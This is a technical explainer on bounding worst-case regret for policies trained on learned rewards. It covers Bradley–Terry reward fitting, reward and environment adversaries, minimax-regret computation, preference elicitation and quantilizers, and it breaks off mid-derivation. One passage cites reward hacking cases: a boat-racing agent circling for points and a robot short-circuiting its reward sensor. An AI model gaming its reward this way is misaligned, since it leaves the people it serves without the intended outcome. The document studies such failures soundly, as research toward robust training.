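# Worst-case regret for policies trained on learned rewards: adversarial reward functions versus adversarial environments

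## What regret measures and what an adversary may choose

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. For many tasks, such as giving helpful answers or writing fair summaries, nobody can write a formula for the reward, but most people can say which of two outputs they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from those preferences. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides RLHF into three steps: developers collect human judgements of the system's outputs, fit a reward function to those judgements, and train the system to score well on the fitted function.

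The learned reward is a function fitted to estimate the true reward, which the people giving feedback would endorse and which the learner never sees in full. Labellers tire, overlook mistakes and can be misled, and they judge only a sample of what the system might do. Training then pushes the system towards whatever the estimate rates highly, even where it is wrong. A developer who is about to train on a learned reward, or a customer or regulator who must rely on the result, therefore has reason to ask for a worst-case guarantee that limits how far the trained system could fall below the best available behaviour.

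A worst-case regret bound depends on what the adversary may change. One approach lets the adversary replace the learned reward with any other reward function consistent with the evidence. Another keeps the reward fixed and lets the adversary change the environment. Both approaches lead to bounds, but a bound against one adversary does not automatically hold against the other, so comparing them requires exact definitions of what each adversary may change.

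### Return and occupancy

The usual model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, transition probabilities and a reward function. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The reward function assigns a number r(s, a) to taking action a in state s. The environment, written P for short, is everything in the MDP except the reward function. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state.

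An episode is a run of a policy from a starting state for a fixed number of steps, H, and its return is the sum of the rewards along the way. Both the policy and the environment can be random, so we compare policies by their expected return, J(π; r, P). Some authors let episodes run forever and multiply a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, with γ below 1, to keep the sum finite. The definitions otherwise stay the same.

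A language model fits the scheme if we treat the prompt as the state and the whole answer as a single action. Each episode then lasts one step, and the environment is just the distribution of prompts.

Expected return has a second form, which does most of the work in any worst-case argument. Let d(s, a) be the expected number of times in an episode that the policy visits state s and takes action a there. This is the occupancy measure of the policy. The expected reward at step t is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the chance of being at that pair at step t times its reward. Adding up over the steps and collecting the terms that belong to the same pair gives

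J(π; r, P) = Σ d(s, a) · r(s, a), summed over all pairs (s, a).

Return is the inner product of the occupancy measure and the reward function. Li and Tsuchiya (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Adversarial MDPs with Unknown Transitions*, write the value of a policy in this form, with losses in place of rewards. In their model each state belongs to one step of the episode, so a policy can visit it at most once and the occupancy measure is a probability. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, use the discounted version and call it visitation frequencies. They also point out that dividing d(s, a) by the total for state s recovers the policy, π(a | s). Choosing a policy therefore amounts to choosing an occupancy measure that the environment permits. The permitted measures satisfy a set of linear equations, which require visits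 into a state to match visits out of it.

A policy's return is the inner product of the reward function and the policy's occupancy measure, which depends on both the policy and the environment. An adversary who replaces the reward function leaves every policy's occupancy measure unchanged. Replacing the environment may change all of these measures, and with them the best achievable return.

### Regret for one policy and regret over many episodes

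The regret of a policy is the best achievable expected return minus its own:

Reg(π; r, P) = [max over π′ of J(π′; r, P)] − J(π; r, P).

Regret is the optimal return minus the policy's return, both measured with the same reward function in the same environment. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the policy is optimal for that MDP. A policy with a low return has small regret if no policy could do much better in that MDP.

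In RLHF, a policy has at least two regrets, which are easy to confuse. Its regret under the learned reward comes from imperfect optimisation, so longer or better training reduces it, and a perfect optimiser brings it to zero. Its regret under the true reward also includes the loss caused by errors in the learned reward, and more training may increase it. Someone who asks for a guarantee wants a bound on regret under the true reward, but the developer can compute only regret under the learned reward.

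Regret also depends on the comparison policy. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines regret against the best policy in some class, given access to the true MDP. If the class is narrow, regret can be small even though much better policies exist outside it. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, bound the shortfall against a chosen target policy, which may not be optimal. This is reasonable because existing data may contain little information about the optimal policy, but the result bounds regret in the full sense only when the target is optimal.

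Much of the theoretical literature studies a different quantity, cumulative regret. There a learner plays T episodes and may change policy after each. Li and Tsuchiya's adversary fixes a separate loss function for every episode in advance, while the transition probabilities stay the same throughout and the learner has to discover them. Written with rewards, where rₜ is the reward function of episode t and πₜ the policy that the learner uses in it,

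cumulative regret = [max over π of Σ J(π; rₜ, P)] − Σ J(πₜ; rₜ, P), summed over t = 1, …, T.

The maximum is outside the sum, so regret compares the learner with the best single policy in hindsight, used for all T episodes. Cumulative regret can therefore be negative. Suppose only the action "left" gives a reward of 1 in the first episode, and only "right" does in the second. Any fixed policy gets a total of 1, but a learner that happens to switch from "left" to "right" gets 2, so its cumulative regret is −1.

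A small cumulative regret is also weak evidence about the regret in any particular episode. If the reward function never changes, cumulative regret is the sum of the regrets of the policies used, and a total of 30 over 1,000 episodes could mean a regret of 0.03 in every episode, or a regret of 1 in each of 30 episodes and none in the rest. A developer who trains one policy and then deploys it needs a bound on that policy's regret. Deriving that from a bound on the learner's cumulative regret requires a further step, such as deploying a policy drawn at random from the T policies the learner used.

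"Policy regret" usually means the regret of a policy, as defined above. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) also gave the term a narrower technical sense, for opponents who react to the learner's past actions.

### From comparisons to a learned reward

People find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to give each a calibrated score, so feedback mostly takes the form of comparisons. A labeller sees a prompt x and two answers, y₁ and y₂, and picks one. To turn such choices into numbers, developers need an assumption about how rewards produce choices. The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians introduced in 1952 for ranking from paired comparisons, is still the predominant one according to Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* It assumes that

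Pr(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))].

Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(x, y₁)) turns the right-hand side into σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function. The preference therefore depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Equal rewards give a preference of 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

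*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way of fitting the model. The developer takes a neural network that maps a prompt and an answer to a number, and adjusts its parameters to minimise the sum of −log σ(r̂(x, preferred answer) − r̂(x, rejected answer)) over the recorded comparisons, where r̂ is the network's output. This is maximum likelihood estimation, which selects the reward function under which the recorded choices were most probable. For example, if 73 of 100 labellers prefer the first of two answers, the fitted difference between the answers' rewards is the logarithm of 73/27, or about 1.

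The Bradley–Terry model is quite restrictive. It implies that odds multiply along a chain, so if people prefer A to B by 2 to 1 and B to C by 3 to 1, they must prefer A to C by 6 to 1. No Bradley–Terry reward can represent a group that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Pukdee and colleagues showed that in such cases, with unlimited data, the fit converges to the member of the model family whose preference probabilities are closest to the real ones. Closeness is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions, averaged over the pairs of answers that labellers compared. Pairs that come up often therefore count for more, while whatever r̂ assigns to pairs that never come up depends on the network's architecture rather than on anyone's judgement. Coverage, meaning how well the comparisons represent what the trained policy will do, therefore limits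 how useful the learned reward can be.

A different kind of gap remains even with perfect data, because comparisons cannot fully determine the reward function. Let r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x), where f is any function of the prompt alone. For two answers to the same prompt, f(x) cancels in the difference, so r and r′ predict the same choices and no number of comparisons can distinguish them. For example, if r gives two answers 2 and 1 and r′ gives them 102 and 101, both predict that 73% of labellers will choose the first. Rafailov and colleagues treat two such reward functions as equivalent. Developers often set the constant for each prompt by convention rather than from data, normalising the learned reward so that its average for that prompt is zero.

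For regret the missing constant is harmless. Let ρ(x) be the probability of prompt x. Then

J(π; r′, P) = J(π; r, P) + Σ ρ(x) · f(x), summed over all prompts x.

The last term does not contain π, so it adds the same amount to the return of every policy, including the best one, and cancels when their returns are subtracted. In the example, a policy that always gives the second answer has a regret of 1 under either function. Rafailov and colleagues show that the best policy also stays the same when training includes the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

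The constant matters for absolute return because the same policy earns 1 under r and 101 under r′. A promise that expected reward will stay above 50 is therefore meaningless. If the opponent may pick any reward function that fits the comparisons equally well, it can subtract an arbitrarily large constant from the reward of every answer to a prompt without contradicting any labeller. The worst-case return of every policy then falls without limit. Zhan and colleagues ran into this problem when they designed an algorithm that plans against the least favourable reward function. They note that comparisons determine the difference in reward between two courses of action, but not the reward of either one. Their algorithm therefore maximises the worst case of the policy's expected return minus the expected reward of a fixed reference distribution. The constant cancels again because it appears in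 both terms.

This cancellation requires that the policy have no influence on which prompts arrive. Conversations of several turns can violate that condition, because the second prompt depends on the first answer. If labellers compare only single replies to the same conversation so far, each stage of the conversation has its own free constant, and a policy can increase the sum of these constants by steering towards stages where they are large. The sum then differs between policies and no longer cancels in the regret. If labellers instead compare whole conversations that begin with the same prompt, only one constant per opening prompt remains free, and the cancellation holds again.

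### Two adversaries

The uncertainty set, U, is the set of reward functions or environments under consideration. The adversary is an imagined opponent who picks the member of U that maximizes the policy's regret. This maximum bounds the policy's regret for every member of U, so it also bounds the actual regret if the true reward function or environment is in U. If the truth lies outside U, the guarantee does not apply, so anyone judging a bound should examine U before considering the bound's size.

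A reward adversary picks the reward function and leaves the environment alone. Regan and Boutilier analyse exactly this opponent. They start from the difficulty of getting a user to state precise rewards, and they let U contain every reward function consistent with what the user has said so far, such as upper and lower limits on the reward of each state-action pair. The worst-case regret of a policy over such a set is

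max over r in U of Reg(π; r, P).

An environment adversary picks the starting states or the transition probabilities, while the reward function stays fixed. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) use such an adversary in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* to generate training tasks, for example by placing the walls of a maze that an agent has to cross. They have a second agent attempt the same maze and measure regret as the second agent's score minus the first's. The formula for worst-case regret is the same as before, except that the maximum is over P in U.

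The set an adversary chooses from can vary both the reward function and the environment. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026), for example, uses a finite set of MDPs that share only their states, actions and discount factor. Treating the two adversaries separately is still useful because evidence about rewards and evidence about environments come from different sources.

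Once the set is fixed, one can ask for the policy that holds up best. Minimax regret is the smallest worst-case regret that any policy can guarantee. For the reward adversary it is

min over π of [max over r in U of Reg(π; r, P)].

If this number is δ, the policy that attains it falls at most δ short of the best policy, whichever member of U is true. Randomising can lower the minimax regret. Suppose one of two actions gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and U contains both possibilities. A policy that always picks the same action has a worst-case regret of 1, while a policy that tosses a fair coin has an expected return of 0.5, and so a regret of 0.5, in both cases. The minimax regret over deterministic policies alone, as computed in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, may therefore be larger than the minimax regret over all policies.

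The maximin value applies the same caution to return itself. It is the largest worst-case return that any policy can guarantee:

max over π of [min over r in U of J(π; r, P)].

Dennis and colleagues trace the maximin rule to the statistician Abraham Wald and minimax regret to Leonard Savage, though Regan and Boutilier add that Savage suggested minimax regret without endorsing it. The two rules can select different policies. An opponent who wants to minimise return in a maze can wall off the goal. Suppose that in an open maze one policy reaches the goal and scores 1, the maximum, while another wanders and scores 0.2. In the walled-off maze both score 0, so their worst-case returns are equal and the maximin rule cannot separate them. Regret in the walled-off maze is also 0 for both, because no policy could have scored higher there. Their worst-case regrets therefore come from the open maze,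 where they are 0 and 0.8, and minimax regret selects the first policy.

Regan and Boutilier prefer minimax regret for uncertain rewards on similar grounds. Under minimax regret, a reward function counts against a policy only if some other policy would do better under it, whereas maximin tends to produce conservative policies that guard against reward functions under which every policy does badly. But someone who must keep a system above an absolute floor may well want the maximin value, provided they have rewards on an absolute scale, which comparisons alone do not supply. If the best achievable return is the same number c for every member of U, regret is c minus return, so the same policy solves both problems.

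The word "minimax" has more than one meaning in this literature. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) uses it for the rule that maximises worst-case utility, which is called maximin above. Li and Tsuchiya call their bound minimax optimal because it grows with the number of episodes, states, actions and steps at the slowest rate that any algorithm can achieve, up to logarithmic factors. Neither usage refers to the smallest worst-case regret of a single policy over a set of rewards.

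In all these definitions, the adversary chooses after the policy is fixed. If the adversary chose a reward function first, the policy could be optimal for that function, and the worst-case regret would be zero. The order also matches RLHF, where developers train the policy before anyone finds out, from its use, how the true reward differs from the learned one.

The adversary makes one choice and keeps it for the whole episode. A stronger adversary could choose afresh at every step. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) credits Iyengar with this distinction between static and dynamic uncertainty. The two adversaries often produce the same worst-case return. This holds if the uncertainty set lets the adversary choose the transitions of each state-action pair independently of the others, and neither the policy nor the adversary's rule changes over time. Regret is more sensitive to the distinction.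 Regan and Boutilier observe that working stage by stage would give the adversary too much power by letting it set rewards independently at each stage, and their method requires a single consistent reward function across time.

### A delivery problem

To illustrate these definitions numerically, suppose an agent has to deliver something. The direct route succeeds with probability 0.9 and the detour with probability 0.8. The agent can also stay where it is for a guaranteed reward of 0.6. The learned reward is r = 1 for a delivery and 0 for a failed attempt.

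Suppose for now that the learned reward is the true one and the probabilities are exact, so the uncertainty set has a single member. The direct route ends in delivery in 0.9 of episodes and in failure in the other 0.1. Only these two frequencies in its occupancy measure affect the return, so the inner product with the rewards is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The detour's return is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. The best achievable return is 0.9, so the direct route has a regret of 0 and the detour has a regret of 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1.

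| Policy | Chance of delivery | Expected return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Detour | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Stay | no attempt | 0.6 | 0.3 |

A policy may also choose at random between options. If it takes the direct route or stays put with equal probability, it delivers with probability 0.45, fails with probability 0.05 and stays put with probability 0.5. Its return is 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75, and its regret is 0.15, halfway between the regrets of the two options. No mixture has a higher return than the direct route, because a mixture's return is a weighted average of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6.

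## Bounding regret over a set of possible reward functions

To bound regret against a reward adversary, an analyst fixes the environment P and chooses a set U of reward functions that might be true. The analyst then computes a policy's largest regret over the reward functions in U, and either checks that it is acceptable or looks for the policy that minimizes it.

Worst-case regret is much easier to calculate when the environment is fixed. Each policy then has the same occupancy measure whichever reward function the adversary chooses, so its return is a linear function of the reward. The best achievable return is the maximum of these linear functions, which makes it convex, meaning that its graph never bends downwards. Regret is the best achievable return minus the policy's own return, which is linear, so regret is convex too. A convex function on an interval reaches its maximum at one of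 the two ends, and on a bounded set with flat sides it does so at a corner, so the adversary only needs to consider the reward functions at those points.

In the delivery problem, suppose the true reward for a delivery is r, somewhere between 0.2 and 1, while the reward is still 0 for a failed attempt and 0.6 for staying put. The direct route returns 0.9r, and the best achievable return is the larger of 0.9r and 0.6. The regret of the direct route is 0.42 at r = 0.2, falls to 0 at r = 2/3 and stays at 0 up to r = 1. Checking the two ends of the range is enough to find the worst-case regret, 0.42.

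### Choosing the reward set

If U contains every reward function, no policy can guarantee low regret. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, prove this for rewards between 0 and 1 that an unknown error may have distorted in any way. They pair each candidate reward function r with 1 − r. With no restriction on the errors, either could have produced the rewards the agent observed, so the agent behaves the same way under both. Let M and m be the highest and lowest returns that any policy can achieve under r, and let J be the agent's own return. In an episode of H steps, a return of J under r means a return of H − J under 1 − r, and the best achievable return under 1 − r is H − m. The agent's regret is then M − J under r and J − m under 1 − r. These add up to M − m, so at least one is (M − m)/2 or more. If some policies collect 10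 in a ten-step task and others collect nothing, no policy can guarantee a regret below 5.

The usefulness of a bound therefore depends on which reward functions U excludes. Regan and Boutilier describe U by linear inequalities, which may come from an expert's limits on individual rewards, from answers to questions or from observed behaviour. A judgement that policy A is at least as good as policy B is also a linear inequality in r, because it means that the inner product of r with A's occupancy measure is at least as large as its inner product with B's. The simplest choice of U is the set of all reward functions within some distance of the learned one, which doesn't require a list of such constraints.

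### From reward error to regret

Let r̂ be the learned reward, r the true reward, π̂ the policy that is optimal for r̂, and π* the policy that is optimal for r. Because the environment is fixed, we can leave P out of the notation. Adding and subtracting the returns under the learned reward splits the regret of π̂ into three parts:

Reg(π̂; r) = [J(π*; r) − J(π*; r̂)] + [J(π*; r̂) − J(π̂; r̂)] + [J(π̂; r̂) − J(π̂; r)].

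The middle bracket cannot be positive, since no policy beats π̂ under r̂. (If training stopped short of the optimum by some amount, the bracket is at most that amount, and it should be added to everything below.) Writing the other brackets with the occupancy measures d* of π* and d̂ of π̂ gives

Reg(π̂; r) ≤ Σ d*(s, a) · [r(s, a) − r̂(s, a)] + Σ d̂(s, a) · [r̂(s, a) − r(s, a)].

Regret can thus arise because the learned reward undervalues what the best policy does or because it overvalues what the trained policy does. Errors on state-action pairs that neither policy visits do not add to regret.

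If the error is at most ε at every pair, each sum is at most Hε, because an occupancy measure adds up to the number of steps. Hence

Reg(π̂; r) ≤ 2Hε.

With a reward error of 0.05, a one-step policy has regret of at most 0.1, but a 20-step policy may have regret as high as 2. With discounting, 1/(1 − γ) replaces the horizon H.

No bound can improve on the factor of 2 without further assumptions. Suppose that two actions both have a learned reward of 0.5 and the policy picks the first. If the true rewards are 0.5 − ε and 0.5 + ε, the policy loses exactly 2ε at every step. The bound can still be loose in a particular problem. In the delivery problem the learned reward is 1, so if the true value is 0.2, the error is 0.8 and the bound is 1.6. Summing the error over the occupancy measures gives a tighter bound of 0.72. The best policy is to stay, which involves no error, and the direct route incurs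 the error only in the 90% of episodes that end in a delivery, which gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The actual regret is 0.42. The tighter bound is 0.3 higher because it discards the middle bracket, and staying is worth 0.3 less than the direct route under the learned reward.

Both occupancy measures sum to H, so a constant error cancels when one expected return is subtracted from the other. The free constant for each prompt in a reward fitted to comparisons cancels in the same way. The bound on regret therefore depends only on the range of the error. If r̂ − r ranges from −0.1 to 0.3, regret is at most 0.4H. One should therefore remove the free constants before measuring ε.

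The assumption that the error is small everywhere is hard to defend. Everitt and colleagues rejected it because all their examples violate it. In one, an agent trained on a boat-racing game scored well by circling in a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, although it lost every race. In another, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In such states the observed reward is high and the true reward is close to zero, so ε is nearly as large as the range of rewards and the bound is vacuous.

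### Average error and coverage

What developers can usually measure is an average. They hold back some of the data, or collect fresh judgements, and check how far the learned reward is off on typical cases. Let μ(s, a) be the share of the data at each state-action pair, and let ε̄ be the average size of the error over the data, which is the sum of μ(s, a) · |r̂(s, a) − r(s, a)|. A policy that visits other pairs than the data did will meet a different average error. To convert one into the other, define the coverage ratio of a policy as

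C(π) = max over (s, a) of [d(s, a)/H] / μ(s, a).

This is the largest factor by which the policy visits any pair more often than the data did. Since d(s, a) is at most H · C(π) · μ(s, a) at every pair, the total error that the policy meets in an episode is at most H · C(π) · ε̄. Putting this into both sums gives

Reg(π̂; r) ≤ H · [C(π*) + C(π̂)] · ε̄.

Suppose episodes last one step, rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average error is 0.01, and the best policy has a coverage ratio of 2. If the trained policy also has a ratio of 2, its regret is at most 0.04. With a ratio of 50, the bound rises to 0.52. With a ratio of 1,000, it rises to 10.02, which is useless because regret in this problem cannot exceed 1. Lowering that bound to 0.1 would require an average error of about 0.0001.

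The bound is uninformative because a learned reward with a small average error can still be completely wrong about the answers a policy gives. A policy reaches a ratio of 1,000 if it always gives a type of answer that makes up 0.1% of the data. If the learned reward has an error of 1 on this type and is exactly right on the rest, its average error is only 0.001. A policy can reach a similar ratio without behaving so extremely. If it makes each word of a 100-word answer just 7% more probable than the process that produced the data, it makes the whole answer about 870 times more probable.

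Measuring the root-mean-square error helps somewhat, because squaring gives large errors more weight. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then replaces C(π) in the bound with its square root. With a root-mean-square error of 0.01 and a ratio of 1,000, the trained policy's part of the bound is about 0.32. With an error of 0.05, it is about 1.6, and the bound is vacuous again. If the policy visits a pair that does not occur in the data, the ratio is infinite and no measurement of average error can help.

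C(π*) is easier to control than C(π̂), because C(π*) depends on whether people collected data on good behaviour, while C(π̂) depends on where training takes the policy, and training favours actions whose reward is overestimated. Changing the reward that the policy is trained on can eliminate either ratio. Suppose the evidence shows that the true reward lies between a lower limit l(s, a) and an upper limit u(s, a) for every state-action pair. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* derives such limits for suspect states from nearby trustworthy states, assuming that the rewards of two states differ by no more than the distance between them.

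An optimist trains on u. The best true return is then at most the trained policy's return under u, and the trained policy's true return is at least its return under l, so

regret ≤ Σ d̂(s, a) · [u(s, a) − l(s, a)].

Everything on the right-hand side is known once training ends. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) uses an optimistic policy in this way to bound regret after training. The bound may well be large, because an optimistic policy favors pairs about which little is known.

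A pessimistic learner trains on l, and the same argument gives the formula with d* in place of d̂. Regret is then small whenever the evidence is good along the best policy's path, even if it is poor elsewhere. Because d* is unknown, this bound depends on an assumption about the data. When the reward is fitted to comparisons, the learner must also measure returns relative to a reference distribution, as Zhan and colleagues do.

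### The policy with the smallest worst-case regret

Optimism and pessimism are both indirect. One can also search for the policy that attains the minimax regret over U. Regan and Boutilier write the search as an optimisation over occupancy measures. Let f be the occupancy measure of the policy we choose and g that of a competing policy. The task is to minimise a number δ subject to

r · g − r · f ≤ δ for every permitted g and every r in U,

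where the dot is the inner product and f must satisfy the linear equations for occupancy measures. The smallest feasible δ is the minimax regret. They call the reward function that maximises the chosen policy's regret the witness reward, and the policy that is optimal for it the witness policy.

In the delivery problem, suppose the agent takes the direct route with probability x and stays otherwise. At r = 1 the direct route is best, and the agent loses 0.3 whenever it stays, so its regret is 0.3(1 − x). At r = 0.2 staying is best, and the agent loses 0.6 − 0.18 = 0.42 whenever it goes, so its regret is 0.42x. Raising x lowers the first regret and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, at x = 0.3/0.72 ≈ 0.417. The worst-case regret is then 0.42 × 0.417 ≈ 0.175.

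| Policy | Regret if r = 0.2 | Regret if r = 1 | Worst-case return | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.42 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Detour | 0.44 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Stay | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Direct 0.417, stay 0.583 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.425 | 0.175 |

To show that no policy has a lower worst-case regret, suppose the adversary draws r at random, with r = 1 with probability 7/12 and r = 0.2 with probability 5/12. A delivery is then worth 2/3 on average. The direct route and staying both have an expected return of 0.6 and the detour has less, so no policy can expect more than 0.6. Someone who knew r before choosing would get 0.9 when r = 1 and 0.6 when r = 0.2, or 0.775 on average. Every policy therefore has an average regret of at least 0.175, and its worst-case regret cannot be below its average.

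The detour doesn't help against this adversary. Both routes earn their return from deliveries, so a low r reduces both returns, and only staying protects against it. The detour returns 0.8r and the direct route returns 0.9r, so moving any probability from the detour to the direct route lowers regret for every r in the set.

The maximin rule picks staying with certainty because staying has the highest worst-case return in the table, 0.6, and any chance of travelling lowers it. If deliveries turn out to have the value the learned reward assigned them, staying has a regret of 0.3, compared with 0.175 for the mixture.

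Mixing lowers worst-case regret because neither travelling nor staying is better for every reward function in the set. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) derives the same pattern for choosing between a treatment and no treatment. The minimax-regret rule is deterministic if the data determine the sign of the treatment's effect, and otherwise it randomises. But the regret of 0.175 is an expected value over the agent's random choices. If r is 0.2, the agent loses 0.42 in the roughly 42% of episodes in which it travels and nothing in the others. A developer who randomises once and then deploys the result permanently gets a policy whose worst-case regret is 0.42 if it travels or 0.3 if it stays, so without randomisation the best choice is to stay.

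### How to compute it, and at what cost

The programme has infinitely many constraints. It is enough to keep one for each corner of U, paired with the policy that is best there, but there can still be too many corners to list. If 50 state-action pairs each have their own lower and upper limit, U has 2⁵⁰ corners, about 10¹⁵. Regan and Boutilier therefore generate constraints as they need them. A master problem finds the policy with the lowest maximum regret over a short list of witness rewards. A subproblem then finds the reward function in U that gives this policy the most regret, which is added to the list. The procedure stops when that regret is no higher than the maximum the master problem found over the list.

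The delivery problem takes three rounds. The first policy is the direct route, which is optimal for the learned reward. The subproblem returns r = 0.2, where this policy has a regret of 0.42. With only this witness, the solution to the master problem is to stay, which has a regret of 0 for it. The subproblem then returns r = 1, where staying has a regret of 0.3. With both witnesses, the solution is the mixture, whose maximum regret over the two is 0.175. The subproblem finds no regret above 0.175, so the search ends.

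At every round, the master problem's value is a lower bound on the minimax regret, because that problem includes only part of U, and the subproblem's value is an upper bound on the current policy's regret. The procedure can therefore stop early and still give a valid bound. On 20 random MDPs with ten states and five actions, Regan and Boutilier saw the gap between the two bounds shrink very quickly in the first rounds.

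The subproblem takes the most computation. It multiplies two of its unknowns, the reward function and the competing policy, so it is not a linear programme. Regan and Boutilier turned it into a mixed-integer programme with one binary variable for each state-action pair, and found the exact method feasible only for small MDPs. Allowing fractional values for these variables makes it much faster, with an average error well under 10% in their tests. However, the reward function this finds may not be the worst one, so the policy's regret under it is only a lower bound on its worst-case regret. A guarantee therefore requires solving the exact subproblem at least once, for the final policy.

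*A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) cites a proof by Xu and Mannor that minimising worst-case regret is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. The difficulty comes from sets that have too many corners to list. Maximising the worst-case return (the maximin value) is much easier, and *Robust Markov Decision Processes* shows that it is a linear programme when the set is bounded and has flat sides. Minimax regret is also a linear programme if U is a finite list of K reward functions, such as an ensemble of K learned rewards. One first computes the best return vᵢ under each reward function rᵢ, and then minimises δ subject to vᵢ − rᵢ · f ≤ δ for i = 1, …, K.

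Oh and Kim first find the nondominated policies, meaning those that are optimal for at least one reward function in U. These policies divide U into regions, one for each policy, and the algorithm moves between neighboring regions until it has found them all. In the delivery problem there are two regions, with staying optimal below r = 2/3 and the direct route optimal above it. The detour is never optimal, so it is excluded before the search for a mixture begins. Oh and Kim report a speed-up of orders of magnitude over an earlier method, since the running time grows only in proportion to the number of nondominated policies. That number can be enormous, so Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, keep only some of these policies, adding and removing them as new information about the reward arrives.

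*Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026) recommends a set of actions in each state instead of a single policy. It makes these sets as large as possible while keeping the regret of every policy that chooses from them within a limit.

### Asking a person to shrink the set

A policy that could observe the true reward while running would soon identify which member of U is correct. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives an example with two actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0 at every step, where the policy is not told which is better. With a discount factor of 0.9, a policy that never observes its rewards can guarantee an expected return of 5 out of a possible 10. A policy that observes them can try one action and then keep to the better one, for an expected return of 9.5. A system trained on a learned reward normally cannot observe the true reward, so information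 about it has to come from people.

Regan and Boutilier reduce regret by asking yes-or-no questions of the form "Is r(s, a) at least b?". Each answer raises the lower bound or lowers the upper bound on r(s, a). People can answer without thinking in numbers because the analyst can recast the question as a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble, a standard technique in decision analysis.

Suppose the analyst in the delivery problem asks whether a delivery is worth at least 0.6, the midpoint of the interval. If the answer is no, staying is optimal for every remaining r, and the minimax regret is zero. If the answer is yes, r lies between 0.6 and 1. The direct route then has a regret of at most 0.06 and staying at most 0.3, so the best mixture takes the direct route with probability 0.83 and has a worst-case regret of 0.05. Either answer therefore reduces the minimax regret from 0.175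 to at most 0.05. Asking about 2/3 instead would reduce it to zero whatever the answer, because the direct route is optimal above 2/3 and staying is optimal below it. The analyst would still be uncertain about r but would know which action to take.

Regan and Boutilier built their main strategy on this idea. For each state-action pair, it multiplies the gap between the upper and lower limits on the reward by how often the current minimax-regret policy, or the witness policy, visits that pair. It then asks about the midpoint of the interval for the pair with the largest product. They compared this strategy with simply halving the largest gap, and also ran both strategies with maximin policies in place of minimax-regret policies. A simulated user answered every question truthfully from a hidden true reward.

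The first test used 20 random MDPs, each with ten states, five actions, 50 unknown rewards and a discount factor of 0.95. With the main strategy, the minimax regret fell to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, or fewer than two per unknown reward. The policy was already close to optimal under the hidden reward after fewer than 50 questions, and the rest served to prove it. At the end, the intervals still had 67.8% of their original total width. Halving the largest gap reduced the width to 15.6% but lowered regret more slowly, so many of its questions were about rewards that had little effect on regret.

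A more realistic test used a small computing centre that divides three units of resource between two servers, each with three levels of demand, giving 90 states, ten actions and 900 state-action pairs. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions. On average, these questions covered only 106.5 different pairs, about 12%, whereas the same strategy with maximin policies asked about 68% of the pairs.

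These results are encouraging when human judgements are limited, because most of the reward function never needs a precise value. But the simulated user made no mistakes. One wrong answer from a real user removes the true reward from U, and the procedure then reports a regret of zero with no uncertainty. Regan and Boutilier left noisy answers to future work.

### Quantilizers

All the bounds so far need a description of the possible errors, whether a maximum, an average or a list of inequalities. Sometimes the developer can describe only behaviour that has been acceptable so far, such as a large collection of human actions. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilizers for this situation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the proposal, illustrates the problem with a system that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether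 it causes a crash.

A quantilizer takes a trusted distribution D over actions and a fraction q. It ranks the actions by learned reward, keeps the highest-ranked ones that together have probability q under D, and samples from D restricted to those actions. If D describes what a trusted person might do, then with q = 0.1 the quantilizer picks a random action from the highest-scoring tenth of that distribution. With q = 1 it imitates D, and as q approaches zero it approaches picking the highest-scoring action that D can produce.

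Restricting D to a part with probability q multiplies the probability of each action in that part by 1/q, and gives every other action a probability of zero. (If a single action straddles the cut-off, the quantilizer takes only as much of its probability as it needs.) The quantilizer's probability of an action, Q(a), is therefore never more than D(a)/q. Now let c be any function that assigns each action a cost of zero or more. Multiplying by c(a) and adding up gives

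Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a).

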